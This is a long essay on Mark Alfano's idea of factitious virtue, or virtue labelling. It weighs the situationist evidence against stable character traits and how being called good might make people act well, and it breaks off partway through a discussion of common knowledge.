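# Factitious virtue: can good character come from self-image and the expectations of others?

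## What is a factitious virtue?

Factitious virtue is virtue-like conduct that a person keeps up because she or the people around her believe she has the virtue. The belief can be false at first. The philosopher Mark Alfano developed the idea in his doctoral dissertation at the City University of New York, *Factitious Virtue* (2011), and again in a 2013 book. His main illustration is a classroom experiment that the psychologists Miller, Brickman and Bolen published in 1975. Some fifth graders were told, falsely, that they were unusually tidy. They became tidier, and stayed so for longer than pupils whom the staff had only urged to tidy up.

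Alfano thinks the same thing can happen with moral character generally. When someone is plausibly called generous in front of others, she tends to come to think of herself as generous and to realise that the others now expect generosity of her. Both push her towards giving. He concludes that people should call one another virtuous even when it isn't true, and should avoid calling one another vicious, since he expects bad labels to work in the same way. This practice is usually called virtue labelling.

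"Factitious" is an uncommon English word for something made rather than naturally grown. It can be misread as "fictitious", but a fictitious virtue would be one that a person neither has nor displays, whereas the pupils did pick up their litter.

### Virtue and conduct that resembles it

In this debate, a virtue is an admirable disposition to notice, feel, choose and act well for the right reasons. A disposition concerns what its bearer would do under given conditions, including conditions that never arise. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Likewise, on Alfano's account, a generous person gives when an opportunity comes, and would also have given had a different one come instead. A record of good deeds therefore can't by itself settle whether someone has a virtue, because having one also depends on what the person would have done in situations that did not arise.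 Aristotle required that the just or temperate person act "from a firm and unshakeable character", and Alfano (2013) uses this line in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* to explain why virtues should be hard to lose.

Virtue depends on a person's reasons as much as on firmness. In the same article, Alfano describes a man named Albert who admits that he did not enjoy his dinner. Albert does so because he sees that he would otherwise deceive the person he is talking to. A second guest might make the same admission because he prides himself on his frankness, or because the whole table knows him as the frank one. Philosophers say that both guests act in accordance with virtue, meaning that they do what a virtuous person would do, but only Albert acts from virtue, meaning that he also does it for a virtuous person's reasons. Neera Badhwar, who reviewed Alfano's book for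 Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses these terms to state his positive thesis that the right techniques can bring most people to act in accordance with the virtues, as opposed to from them.

The second guest is moved partly by his self-concept, meaning his beliefs about his own traits. Alfano grants that this is an odd motive for a virtuous person to have. He tells a joke about a rabbi who pretends to sleep on his deathbed while his students praise his many virtues, then opens his eyes to ask why nobody has mentioned his modesty. Alfano also follows Bernard Williams, who observed that honest people seldom reason from their own honesty. They usually think "that would be a lie" rather than "I am an honest person". Factitious virtue, at least where it works through self-concept, requires the thought about oneself.

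For a virtue to be factitious, the belief must sustain the conduct as well as start it. Suppose one of the labelled pupils discovers that she likes an orderly room, and would now keep one even if nobody visited and she never thought about what sort of person she is. Her tidiness is no longer factitious, although it began with a label.

### Fact, fiction and factition

Alfano calls a statement a factition if it is false when a speaker makes it but comes true later because the speaker made it or because somebody believed it. "You are a tidy class" is a fact if the class is already tidy, and a fiction if the class is slovenly and stays slovenly. It is a factition if the class is slovenly but becomes tidy because it was told this or believed it. On the usual view of assertion, people should say only what is true, and a compliment to someone's character must be either fact or fiction. Alfano adds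 the third category because he thinks those two leave out the passage of time.

Alfano reaches the idea through two better-known phenomena. One is the placebo effect. Sarah, who has cancer, believes that she will recover if a televangelist prays over her. He does, so she concludes that she will recover. Suppose she does recover, and that her confidence helped. Alfano stipulates this case to show the structure of the reasoning, and it is not evidence that belief cures cancer. Sarah's argument is valid and its conclusion is true, even though its premise about the televangelist's powers is false.

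The other is the self-fulfilling prophecy, which also requires an audience. Alfano imagines Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, announcing one Sunday evening, without any evidence, that the stock market will crash the next day. Shareholders sell, and it crashes. If he had kept the prediction to himself, the market would not have crashed. The crash does not depend on everyone trusting him, because a shareholder who is sure he is lying still has reason to sell if she thinks enough others will believe him.

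Virtue labelling has something of each. It works through a belief about oneself, as a placebo does, and through a public announcement, as a prophecy does. Alfano reconstructs the pupil's thinking like this:

- If the teacher says I am tidy, then I am tidy.
- If I am tidy, then I shall act tidily.
- The teacher says I am tidy.
- Hence, I shall act tidily.

Sarah believed that she would recover, and she did. In the pupil's case, the conclusion that she will act tidily comes true, but the belief on which it rests, that she is tidy, may never become true. It won't if being tidy means having a disposition that would show itself in other rooms and under other teachers, long after everyone had forgotten the announcement. Alfano concedes in the dissertation that the attribution of tidiness, in that full sense, never becomes true, and that it would perhaps be most accurate to say that labelling produces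 a simulation of virtue. He also considers a solution, for which he thanks Michael Levin, a member of his committee. If the statements are dated, "tidy at the time of the announcement" can be false and "tidy afterwards" true. But traits are not supposed to come and go like this. If an honest man seems to turn dishonest overnight, we naturally conclude that he was never honest.

So the slogan that a factitious attribution makes itself true is too strong as it stands. The attribution makes a prediction about the person's conduct come true, but whether the person also gains the virtue depends on what one takes a virtue to be.

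### Two kinds of expectation

Apart from trusting the teacher's word, the pupil reasons only from a belief about herself, not from any belief about what others think of her. This route from label to conduct is *reflexive expectation*, a person's own belief that she is virtuous and will act accordingly. *Social expectation* is her perception that other people believe she will, or should, act well. This perception moves her even if it is wrong.

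A single remark often changes both a person's self-image and what others expect of them, so the two are easy to confuse, but either can change alone. A woman who takes a personality test in private and reads, wrongly, that she is generous has a new belief about herself, but nobody expects anything new of her. A man who thinks he is stingy, but whose colleagues toast him as the most generous person in the office, may well buy the next round because they expect him to be generous.

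Alfano suspects that self-concept alone may be too weak to produce the effect, and holds that believing oneself virtuous motivates less than also knowing that others believe it. In a 2014 interview with a University of Oregon magazine, Cascade's *Virtue & Vice*, he said he did not think conduct, self-concept and social expectation could ever be entirely separate. He also described a loop between them: the labelled person acts as the label suggests, and the person who applied it takes this as proof of having been right, without noticing their own part in causing it. That may usually be what happens, but self-concept and social expectation should still predict different conduct in some circumstances. For instance, if the labelled person moves to a town where nobody has heard of her generosity, she keeps her opinion of herself but mostly leaves her old neighbours' expectations behind.

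### Where the proposal came from

Alfano came to labelling through the debate over whether most people have virtues at all. Virtue ethics, a family of moral theories descended chiefly from Aristotle, starts with what sort of person to be and treats rules and consequences as secondary. Alfano argues that virtue ethicists are committed to the psychological claims that a virtuous person responds consistently to the relevant reasons, that her virtue helps to explain and predict what she does, and that almost anyone can be virtuous. Situationists, chiefly John Doris and Gilbert Harman among philosophers, hold that situations explain conduct better than broad character traits do. They reply that most people's helpfulness varies with such things as a smell, a mood or the presence of bystanders. This challenges the claims taken together. A virtue ethicist can keep the others by saying that virtue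 is rare, but must then give up the claim that almost anyone can attain it.

Alfano responded by accepting much of the evidence and putting it to use. If situations have this much influence, people can choose them carefully or create them, which he compares to choosing a restaurant that serves healthy food or cooking at home. Labelling is a way of creating a situation, since a guest whose honesty has just been praised in front of the whole table is in a different situation from the one she was in a minute earlier. He calls such devices moral technology, which Janning (2014), in a review of *Character as Moral Fiction*, describes as an attempt to bridge the gap between an account of how people should be and an account of how they behave.

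The term "factitious virtue" has a narrower and a broader sense. In the argument about labelling, it covers conduct that results from being thought virtuous. In the 2013 article, Alfano applies it more broadly to any use of situations to simulate full virtues. One of his examples is the statue of Epicurus in the garden of the philosopher's school, which he speculates served to make the pupils feel watched. But a statue can make someone feel watched even if nobody believes she is virtuous. The narrower sense is more useful for asking whether good character can come from self-image and the expectations of others.

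*Character as Moral Fiction* (Alfano, 2013) came out in February 2013, a few months before that article. Its first half is based on the dissertation, and it extends the idea to intellectual virtues, so that telling children they are hard-working should make them more studious. The publisher's summary also contains a bolder thesis, that virtue and character are social constructs and that there is no virtue without social reinforcement. Alfano already treats virtue in the book as a "triadic relation", and the abstract of his paper *What are the bearers of virtues?* lists the three parties as the agent, the people around her, and the non-social environment. If that is right, the expectations of others are part of the virtue itself, which is a much less cautious view than Alfano's in 2011 and leaves much less reason to use the word "simulation".

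### Hypocrisy, signalling and habituation

A hypocrite professes a virtue and does not live by it. In factitious virtue, someone else attributes the virtue to a person, who then acts accordingly. The tidy pupils were not pretending, since they presumably believed what they had heard. The man whose colleagues toast him is a harder case, because he doesn't believe the toast, doesn't correct it, and is generous while they are looking. If he is then mean to his family at home, most people would call that hypocrisy. If he is generous wherever anyone might hold him to it, the charge of hypocrisy is weaker and rests mainly on his silence about his motives.

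Virtue signalling is the display of good conduct or good opinions in order to be thought well of. The signaller acts so that others will believe she is virtuous, whereas a person labelled virtuous acts because others, or she herself, already believe it. This distinction blurs over time, because someone with a reputation for generosity will sooner or later give partly to protect it, and to an observer her donation looks like anyone else's.

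Aristotelian habituation is the most serious comparison, because it also starts with people who lack the virtue and gets them to act as if they had it. The learner does just things, for the right reason and with pleasure, until they come from a settled character. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Badhwar distinguishes the two by durability and motive. Factitious virtue is unstable because it needs constant social reinforcement. Its bearer wants to preserve her self-image and live up to what others expect, whereas the Aristotelian is typically moved by the virtue itself.

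Badhwar also points out that labelling is new only as a philosophical theory. Parents and teachers have long told children that they are kind or honest in the hope of making them so, alongside other methods of habituation. If the practice is that old and common, she argues, many adults should have factitious virtues by now, yet Alfano himself argues in his case against traits that consistently virtuous conduct can't be found. Labelling would then seem less effective than he thinks. Alfano hardly disputes the premise, since he told Cascade that people do this all the time without realising it, particularly in schools. He could answer that everyday labelling is haphazard, and that the same teachers who call one child studious call another lazy. That reply seems fair, but it makes his proposal more modest, because the benefit then depends on people labelling with some care and continuing to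 do so.

### Four separate questions

Experiments can test whether labelling works by measuring whether conduct improves after the praise. An improvement alone would not show whether the praise had produced a lasting change in self-concept, a response to an audience, or a brief change in behaviour. Even a complete psychological explanation would not settle whether the result is a virtue, because that depends on how much we require of a virtuous person's reasons and of her independence from other people. Whether one may tell someone a falsehood about her character to improve it is a separate question. Almost any combination of answers is possible. For example, an honest compliment might have no effect, and a lie might make a class sincerely and permanently tidy but still wrong the children who believed it.

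## Do people have stable moral traits?

Alfano recommends labelling partly because he doubts that most people already have virtues or could acquire them by the route Aristotle describes. The need for a substitute for virtue depends on how well justified those doubts are. They rest mostly on experiments in social psychology, and by 2018 he had stopped trusting some of the most striking experiments.

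### Four claims about virtue

Alfano attacks four claims together: consistency, explanatory power, predictive power and egalitarianism, which holds that almost anyone can be virtuous. Consistency concerns a person's reasons. In most contexts, a generous man treats other people's needs as a reason to give, whatever his mood and whoever is asking.

Alfano softens the last claim to say only that almost anyone can reliably act in accordance with virtue. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Badhwar finds this odd because Alfano himself proposes that the right techniques can bring most people to do so. If labelling works, then, the softened claim is true.

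Some virtues require more consistent behaviour than others, and so should allow better predictions. Alfano calls honesty, justice and fidelity high-fidelity virtues because they require near-perfect consistency. A woman who refrains from stealing 70 per cent of the time when she could steal is not honest. Generosity, diligence and tact are low-fidelity virtues, which require only that a person act on them much more consistently than someone without them would be expected to. Someone who gives to charity on a fifth of the occasions when he could may well be charitable. A single lapse can therefore be strong evidence against honesty but almost none against generosity.

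### Cheating children, hurried seminarians and a dime

The best evidence about honesty is also the oldest, a 1928 study by the psychologists Hartshorne and May that Alfano summarises in his dissertation. They gave 10,865 schoolchildren chances to steal, to lie, and to cheat in tests, homework, athletic contests and parlour games. The average correlation between pairs of situations was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It should have been higher if children came in honest and dishonest types, because those who cheated in one setting would have tended to cheat in the others. The children were much more consistent within a narrow kind of situation. A child who cheated on one spelling test was likely to cheat on the next, but this was a poor predictor of whether she would cheat in other ways, and a worse one of whether she would steal or lie.

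In Darley and Batson's 1973 experiment on helping, students at Princeton Theological Seminary filled in a questionnaire about their religious outlook and then prepared a short talk, either on job prospects or on the parable of the Good Samaritan. The experimenters told some of them that they had time to spare, some that they were just on time and some that they were late. On the way to give the talk, each student passed a man slumped on the ground, who was working with the experimenters. Sixty-three per cent of the students with time to spare helped him, compared with 10 per cent of those who were late. Neither religious outlook nor the subject of the talk made a difference.

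Alfano concludes that the students who failed to help when rushed would have helped if they had had time. Random assignment supports this only as a claim about averages. If hurry never makes anyone more helpful, the two percentages imply that about half of the students would have helped only when they weren't rushed. That leaves a tenth who would have stopped however late they were, and over a third who would have walked past even with time to spare.

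Isen and Levin's 1972 experiment found a larger effect from a more trivial cause. Some callers found a dime in the coin return of a public telephone. Shortly after each call, a stranger dropped papers in the caller's path. According to *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975), 88 per cent of the callers who found a dime helped to pick up the papers, against 4 per cent of those who found none.

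Later experiments with the dime had mixed results. Alfano cites a 1979 experiment by Batson and colleagues that reproduced the effect. But FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a failure to replicate a companion experiment, in which people who found a dime had been more likely to post an apparently lost letter. Weyant and Clark repeated that experiment in 1976 and found no such difference. Since they used letters and not dropped papers, their result doesn't refute the 88 and 4 per cent figures, but it makes it harder to believe that finding a dime has such a large effect on helping in general.

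Other experiments varied the surroundings. In *Environmental Noise Level as a Determinant of Helping Behavior*, Mathews and Canon (1975) studied 132 people in a laboratory and in the field, and found that those exposed to 85 decibels of white noise were less likely to offer help than those in quieter conditions.

Alfano stresses that noises and dimes are not temptations. A man who keeps a lost wallet because he wants the money is responding to a reason, though a bad one, and virtue ethicists have always discussed such people at length. But finding or not finding a dime gives no one a reason to help a stranger pick up her papers or to leave them on the pavement. If things like this decide what people do, then people are not responding to moral reasons at all.

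### From single acts to averages

Situationists often cite a ceiling of about 0.3 on the correlation between a measure of someone's trait and what she does on a particular occasion. The figure goes back to a review that the psychologist Walter Mischel published in 1968. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the trait accounts for, where variance measures how much people differ in what they do. The square of 0.3 is 0.09, so a trait at the ceiling accounts for 9 per cent of the variance and leaves 91 per cent to everything else. (In the dissertation, Alfano writes that dispositions account for at most 30 per cent of behaviour, which mistakes the correlation for the share.)

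Situations do not account for all of the other 91 per cent. Alfano cites a 1983 paper by Funder and Ozer that puts the upper limit for situational influences at a correlation of roughly 0.4, or 16 per cent of the variance. He adds that what traits and situations do not separately explain may come from how particular people react to particular situations, from some other factor, or from chance.

Adding up many acts changes the picture much more. Suppose that any two of a person's acts correlate at r across people, and that each act has a variance of 1. Take two separate totals of k acts each. Their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together, is k²r, because every act in one total pairs with every act in the other. The variance of each total is k + k(k − 1)r. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the totals, which is known as the Spearman-Brown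 formula:

correlation between totals = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If single acts correlate at 0.2, the formula gives a correlation of 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83, between totals of 20 acts. So although one act accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in another, the total of 20 acts accounts for about 69 per cent of the variance in the next 20. On the same assumptions, Hartshorne and May's 0.23 implies a correlation of about 0.75 between one set of ten honesty tests and another. Real conduct fits the formula only roughly, since some pairs of situations are much more alike than others.

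Averages are less useful for predicting single acts. Under the same assumptions, a total of 20 acts correlates with the next single act at only about 0.41, and no number of observations can raise that correlation above the square root of 0.2, about 0.45. Someone who can predict fairly well how generous a friend will be over the next year may still have very little idea whether she will give this afternoon.

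This is why Alfano thought aggregation at best a Pyrrhic victory for the defenders of traits. Virtue ethicists such as Alasdair MacIntyre want virtues to explain particular actions, and studies suggest that ordinary observers usually can't detect a correlation of 0.3. In the 2013 article, Alfano accepts aggregation for low-fidelity virtues such as grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals. Angela Duckworth and her colleagues measured grit with a short questionnaire and linked it to school grades, staying on at the West Point military academy and success in the National Spelling Bee. Alfano rejects aggregation for high-fidelity virtues such as intellectual honesty. The biologist Marc Hauser faced sanctions for eight counts of scientific misconduct in a career of decades, and Alfano thinks eight failures may be enough to disqualify Hauser from counting as intellectually honest, however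 many papers he wrote honestly.

That seems right about the word "honest", but it doesn't settle whether people have stable traits. A boy who cheats on one test in five, year after year, is not honest, but he does have a stable disposition, which would be useful for his teachers to know about.

### Three defences, and Alfano's answers

Some defenders of virtue reply that it was always supposed to be rare, so experiments on ordinary people can't count against it. Alfano calls this reply the dodge. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told ordinary people to give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks, and about two thirds continued to the highest shock level. The philosopher Christine Swanton takes the participants' intense distress as a sign of incomplete virtue. Alfano answers that the dodge gives up more than egalitarianism, because a virtue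 so rare explains little of what people do.

He adds that learners who are not yet virtuous would have to ask what an imaginary virtuous person would do. That separates their reasons from their motives, a fault that virtue ethicists find in rival theories. But labelling has the same fault, since it leads the learner to think about her own character when she should be thinking about her friend. Badhwar also thinks Alfano is too quick to dismiss the idea that perfect virtue is something to aspire to rather than reach.

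Another defence, the retreat, replaces global traits, which people show in every situation that offers the same reason to act, with local ones. John Doris would replace courage with battlefield courage, courage in storms, courage at heights and so on, and might even separate courage under rifle fire from courage under artillery fire. This fits the children who cheated only on spelling tests. Alfano objects that virtues are best distinguished by the reasons they respond to. Courage responds to a threat to something valuable, whatever type of gun is involved. There might also be too many local traits for anyone to list. Badhwar suggests a middle course, in which a woman who is just in many important but narrowly defined contexts, and unjust in a few lesser ones, has a justice that is wide-ranging overall.

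The third defence, which Alfano calls the counterattack, holds that the experiments don't test the traits they are meant to test. John Sabini and Maury Silver object that picking up a stranger's papers is too trivial to reveal much about character. Alfano agrees about the dime experiment, but not about the man slumped in the seminarians' path or Milgram's shocks. Rachana Kamtekar suggests that Milgram's participants may have been expressing another trait, obedience, that outweighed their compassion. Alfano replies that obedience varied between versions of Milgram's experiment. Full obedience fell from 65 per cent when the victim was in another room to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when the participant had to hold his hand to the electrode. It was 20 per cent when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. When the experimenter took the victim's place, every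 participant stopped as soon as he told them to, although that could also be obedience. A general trait of obedience doesn't explain the other differences, but those differences don't rule out a disposition to obey an authority who is standing nearby.

Gopal Sreenivasan argues that one-off experiments with different people in each group can't show whether any individual is consistent. Psychologists would have to follow the same people through different situations over weeks or years to find out. Alfano replies that a single failure can refute a high-fidelity virtue, just as a single tails shows that a coin doesn't have two heads, though a single heads would tell us very little. His argument works for honesty but not for kindness, a low-fidelity virtue and the one that most of the situationists' favourite experiments test. Badhwar objects that Alfano admits how hard it is to refute low-fidelity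 virtues by experiment, but forgets this when he discusses the helping studies.

Badhwar's main objection is that Alfano has no reason to assume that if a pleasant smell or a good mood helps to cause a kind act, kindness can't also have been necessary. A good mood may help people notice that someone needs them, much as good eyesight does, or make it easier to act on a concern they already have. A noisy lawnmower would keep most of us from working well, but nobody concludes from this that most people can't work. She says there would be cause for worry only if people hardly ever helped without such a boost.

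The dime experiment, taken at face value, comes close to showing that, since only 4 per cent helped without the coin. Badhwar's objection is therefore more convincing if that figure is an anomaly. Experiments on emergencies suggest that it is. When participants heard someone in another room apparently having an epileptic seizure, 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener tried to help. The proportion fell to 62 per cent when they believed one other person was listening and to 31 per cent when they believed four others were. Bystanders make a large difference, but most people who think they are alone do help, as one would expect if they had some kindness.

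### Stable but not virtuous

Many participants in the dispute assume that people either have virtues or have no general moral traits. In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of states. Someone's kindness, for example, is the whole spread of how kindly she behaves on many occasions. Westra's *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* illustrates the idea with extraversion. Even a very outgoing person will behave like an extreme introvert at some point in an ordinary week, but her average stays much the same over time. On this view, a person's traits can be stable even though her behavior varies, because the trait is the pattern of variation.

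Drawing on the literature on helping, the philosopher Christian Miller thinks that most people have what he calls mixed traits, which are stable and general but are neither virtues nor vices. Someone with a mixed helping trait tends to help when she feels guilty, wants to keep up a good mood, or wants to look good to herself or others, and sometimes helps out of real concern for another person. She tends not to help when she fears embarrassment. By Miller's standard, a minimally compassionate person typically tries to help at least when the need is obvious and the effort very small, and he finds that most people fall short even of that. He sees the same pattern in aggression, lying and cheating. If he is right, ordinary people do have a lasting character, but it is usually a mistake to call them "generous" or "mean".

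Westra accepts that Miller's survey is broad enough for its conclusion to stand without many of the old and small studies, but thinks the conclusion makes a false prediction. If most people have mixed traits and observers have words only for virtues and vices, observers should often disagree about who is kind, just as doctors who knew of only two rare viruses would disagree about patients with an unknown virus that sometimes produces a symptom of each. In fact, observers agree moderately well. A meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones found that different observers' ratings of the same person correlated at about 0.40 for agreeableness and 0.44 for conscientiousness, and that self-ratings correlated with others' ratings at 0.71 and 0.82 respectively.

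These figures show that observers detect something stable, though it may not be moral character. Westra concedes that the questionnaires partly measure manners and popularity. Observers might also agree because they have heard the same gossip. If Alfano is right that people come to see themselves as others see them and behave accordingly, labelling would itself produce considerable agreement between the two views. Westra also suggests that ordinary standards of virtue and vice apply only within a limited social range, which the evidence for mixed traits fails to capture. A man who ignores a stranger's dropped papers might still be kind in the sense that matters to his friends.

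### Alfano's revision of 2018

By 2018, psychologists had tried to repeat many of their field's best-known experiments and had often failed. In *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano concluded that the evidence most troubling for virtue was also among the least reliable, especially the evidence for priming and framing effects. In these, an incidental cue or a change of wording supposedly alters what people do without their knowing it. His example is a person who treats others coldly because something has subliminally primed her with physical coldness. Such a person does not fit into virtue theory at all, whereas someone who gives in to temptation fits easily. A later paper, *No Evidence That Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth*, found no evidence for the corresponding effect of warmth.

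John Bargh's study of elderly priming, probably the most famous case, appeared to show that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Doyen and colleagues did not find the effect when they used a larger sample and an objective measure of walking speed, according to *Elderly Priming* (2026) on Replication Index, a blog strongly critical of this literature. Bargh attributed the failure to differences in procedure, such as an instruction to go straight down the hall, which he thought drew attention to walking. The wider dispute continues. The blog cites a 2022 reanalysis by Sotola, which suggests that only about 12 per cent of the significant results would be significant again if the studies were repeated, and a 2023 meta-analysis in which Dai and colleagues defend the effects as real.

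Alfano faults both sides of the debate. The critics of virtue relied on a biased selection of evidence. The defenders could have pointed out the flaws in this evidence, but most argued that no evidence could bear on virtue or adjusted their theories until none did. He compares this to looking for God in the gaps of science.

He still holds that situations explain more of people's behaviour than traits do. By his account of a 2014 paper by Rauthmann and colleagues, eight features of situations explain between 24 and 74 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and the main personality traits explain between 3 and 18 per cent. The eight features are duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality (DIAMONDS). He also says that situations explain about twice as much as traits, which is hard to reconcile with those ranges, because their midpoints differ by a factor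 of nearly five.

The interpretation of the comparison has changed more than the numbers have. A job that somebody must do, a chance to deceive and the presence of a possible partner all give people reasons to act, good or bad. Evidence that people respond to such reasons supports the picture of human agency that virtue theory assumes. The hurried seminarians are a fairly good example, because a student who is late for a talk has a duty to the people waiting for him. He may have made the familiar moral mistake of giving that duty far too much weight against the needs of a man in distress.

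The effects of persons and situations are also harder to separate than they seem. *Measuring the Situational Eight DIAMONDS Characteristics of Situations* describes its eight characteristics as dimensions on which people perceive situations. Two people in the same shop may disagree about whether it offers a chance to deceive anyone, and an honest person may not notice the chance. Insofar as the ratings come from the person in the situation, some of the variance credited to situations comes from how she sees them, which matters here because noticing the right things is part of virtue.

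Alfano still doubts that most people have demanding virtues such as honesty. He takes Fleeson's results to show that most people behave predictably but have traits of low or medium fidelity at best. Even such traits can matter a great deal in the long run. People who score low on propriety, a dimension in one model of personality, are much more likely to have driven drunk, shoplifted or assaulted someone at least once in their lives.

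### What is left of the motive for factitious virtue

*Virtue ethics and situationism* (Bock, 2025) argues that the situationist challenge remains intact, because the accounts of character that fit the evidence tend to reduce virtue to something that is no longer broad or exemplary. Bock proposes a virtue of proper deliberation that people sustain for themselves, with help from Stoicism and psychotherapy. If this is feasible, it would answer the same worry as labelling without depending on other people's expectations.

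The original argument for factitious virtue was that situations have great power over people who lack virtues, so we should learn to use that power. The failed replications weaken that argument, but they don't count directly against labelling. A label gives someone a reason to act, because she may want to be the person described or may not want to disappoint those who heard the description. This makes it quite different from finding a dime or reading a word about old age. Labelling could work even if no priming effect were real, and someone who believes in stable traits could recommend it too.

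Labelling people as virtuous looks most necessary for virtues that demand near-perfect consistency, such as honesty. Tidiness, Alfano's main example, seems closer to diligence, a low-fidelity virtue that requires only a good average, which many people may already have. For such traits, Fleeson's view suggests the more modest aim of raising a person's average a little. Telling someone whose giving is average that she is generous would then be an exaggeration rather than a plain falsehood. But the stability that reduces the need for labelling also makes it less likely to work. If people's averages hardly change from one year to the next, a teacher's remark is unlikely to change them much.

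## How could being called good make a person act well?

A remark about someone's character can change what she does only by changing what she believes or wants. Alfano explains the change in belief by comparing labelling with the placebo effect and the self-fulfilling prophecy. Neither comparison explains why someone would want to act on her new belief, so he also needs a theory of social norms.

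### A true conclusion from a false premise

Sarah, the cancer patient who trusts the televangelist, reaches a true conclusion from a false premise. Alfano compares her reasoning with Edmund Gettier's famous cases in the theory of knowledge. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's conclusion is true only by luck. Sarah's false belief, by contrast, helps make her conclusion true.

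The pupil who is called tidy relies on a false premise, "If the teacher says I am tidy, then I am tidy". The teacher did say it, and tidy people act tidily almost by definition. But the pupil assumes that the teacher would not call an untidy child tidy, and the staff in the experiment called untidy children tidy.

The pupil's conclusion, "I shall act tidily", could be either a prediction or a decision. Sarah only needs a prediction, since recovering isn't an action she has to perform. The pupil has to get up and collect the litter, and predicting that she will do so gives her no reason to do it, just as predicting that she will be late tomorrow would give her no reason to be late.

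Badhwar's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds a motive missing from Alfano's version: people want to live up to their own idea of themselves and to what others expect. The pupil's reasoning becomes something like "I am tidy, a tidy person wouldn't leave that wrapper there, and I want to go on being tidy, so I'll pick it up". A child who doesn't mind being untidy could accept every premise of Alfano's version and still leave the wrapper on the floor. If Badhwar is right, labels should work best for traits the hearer already admires.

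The false premise also matters less over time. After a week of picking up wrappers, the pupil can point to her own conduct and no longer has to take the teacher's word. Badhwar reports that Alfano defends such beliefs on similar grounds. They break the rule that beliefs should rest on evidence when people first adopt them, but satisfy it later. But the pupil's new evidence shows only that she tidies, not that she would have done so without the label, and she would need to know that to be sure she has the trait.

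### Believing that others believe

In the example of the central banker who predicts a crash, the effect depends on how the news gets out. Alfano says that if Bernanke whispered his prediction to a single shareholder, nothing would happen. If he whispered it to every shareholder separately, a crash would still be less likely than after a press conference, because each shareholder wouldn't know that the others had heard it too.

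After a public announcement, some shareholders sell because they believe Bernanke, and others because they expect too many people to believe him. More cynical shareholders sell because they expect both groups to sell, and Alfano notes that the series could continue indefinitely. The market could crash even if nobody believed the prediction, as long as enough people thought others would act on it. Those who neither believe Bernanke nor expect anyone else to believe him end up with worthless shares. Alfano compares this with a newspaper beauty contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by choosing the faces they think other readers will choose.

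Alfano doesn't set out the corresponding argument for the tidy pupil, but it would go roughly like this:

- The teacher has told everyone that I am tidy.
- So the others think I am tidy, and expect me to act tidily.
- If they expect it of me, I shall act tidily.
- Hence, I shall act tidily.

All the premises of this argument can be true before the pupil is tidy, or even thinks she is. The argument therefore also applies to people who know the praise is undeserved, like the stingy man whose colleagues toast his generosity.

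The third line is the weak point. A shareholder who expects others to sell has an obvious reason to sell, since he will lose his money if he doesn't. The pupil gets no such benefit from picking up litter. Other people's expectations influence her only if she cares about meeting them, and the comparison with prophecies doesn't explain why she would.

### When a label works

Labelling doesn't always work, so Alfano limits his claim to cases where the label is plausible, the speaker announces it publicly, and the person labelled has a roughly correct idea of the virtue.

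Most obviously, the label has to be plausible. Alfano says that calling Ebenezer Scrooge generous would make him scoff rather than donate. He cites experiments in which labels worked best when a person had just done something that fitted the label, or when the label matched what she already thought of herself. People seem to look for some evidence before they accept a compliment, though not necessarily strong evidence.

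A label can change someone's self-image only if she finds it plausible, and it can change what she thinks others expect of her only if she thinks they find it plausible. The man being toasted thinks the toast is absurd, but he can still feel pressure to live up to it if his colleagues seem to mean it. Scrooge might therefore be easier to influence at a dinner with strangers than among people who know him, though he would still have to care what the strangers thought.

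Plausibility limits the proposal in another way. Alfano recommends attributing virtues to people whether or not they have them, but people find a compliment plausible partly because they assume the speaker wouldn't have given it to just anyone. If a teacher calls every class tidy, the classes will eventually stop believing it.

Alfano gives two reasons why the label must be public. Public praise makes the person more likely to believe the label, and it makes the audience expect her to live up to it, which she can see. The first reason is weak. A quiet word from a trusted teacher can also change how a child thinks of herself, and may be more convincing because the teacher has nobody to impress. Alfano contrasts public praise with tacitly labelling someone courageous, which has no effect on her, but praise can also be spoken in private. Publicity is therefore needed for the audience's expectations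 to influence her, but not for her self-image to change.

The requirement of a correct conception, which Alfano credits to Brian Robinson, is that the person must understand what the label means. Suppose a man is thoroughly unreasonable but believes he is reasonable. If others call him reasonable, he has no cause to change and may become worse, because they seem to approve of what he already does.

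Badhwar discusses a dishonest politician who hears himself called honest and concludes that the speaker is too naive to see through him. The problem needn't be that he misunderstands honesty. Being called honest gives him more opportunity to cheat, because people who think he is honest have less reason to check. This difficulty is worse for honesty than for tidiness, because a good lie leaves the liar's reputation intact, while anyone can see from a littered classroom that the label was wrong.

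Alfano thinks bad labels do harm through the same mechanism: a person called vicious comes to see herself that way, thinks others expect her to behave viciously, and so wants to. In 2011 he knew of no direct experiments on this, so he relied partly on the failure of exhortation. Telling children that they should be tidy suggests that they aren't, and he thinks the pupils may have believed that suggestion. But the pupils whom the staff urged to tidy up did so for a while and then returned to their old routine. If the suggestion had worked as a bad label, they would probably have become messier than before.

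Good and bad labels may change beliefs in the same way, but the desire to live up to them applies mainly to the good ones. A child may believe that she is slovenly, and that her classmates think so too, without wanting to be slovenly, and her classmates will not be disappointed if she tidies up. If bad labels do harm people, it may be for some other reason, such as discouragement or resentment.

### What does an announcement make common knowledge?

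Alfano's argument for publicity depends on common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a class in which each student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, but each student might think she is the only one who knows. If the instructor had told the whole class the day before, no student who was there could think that.

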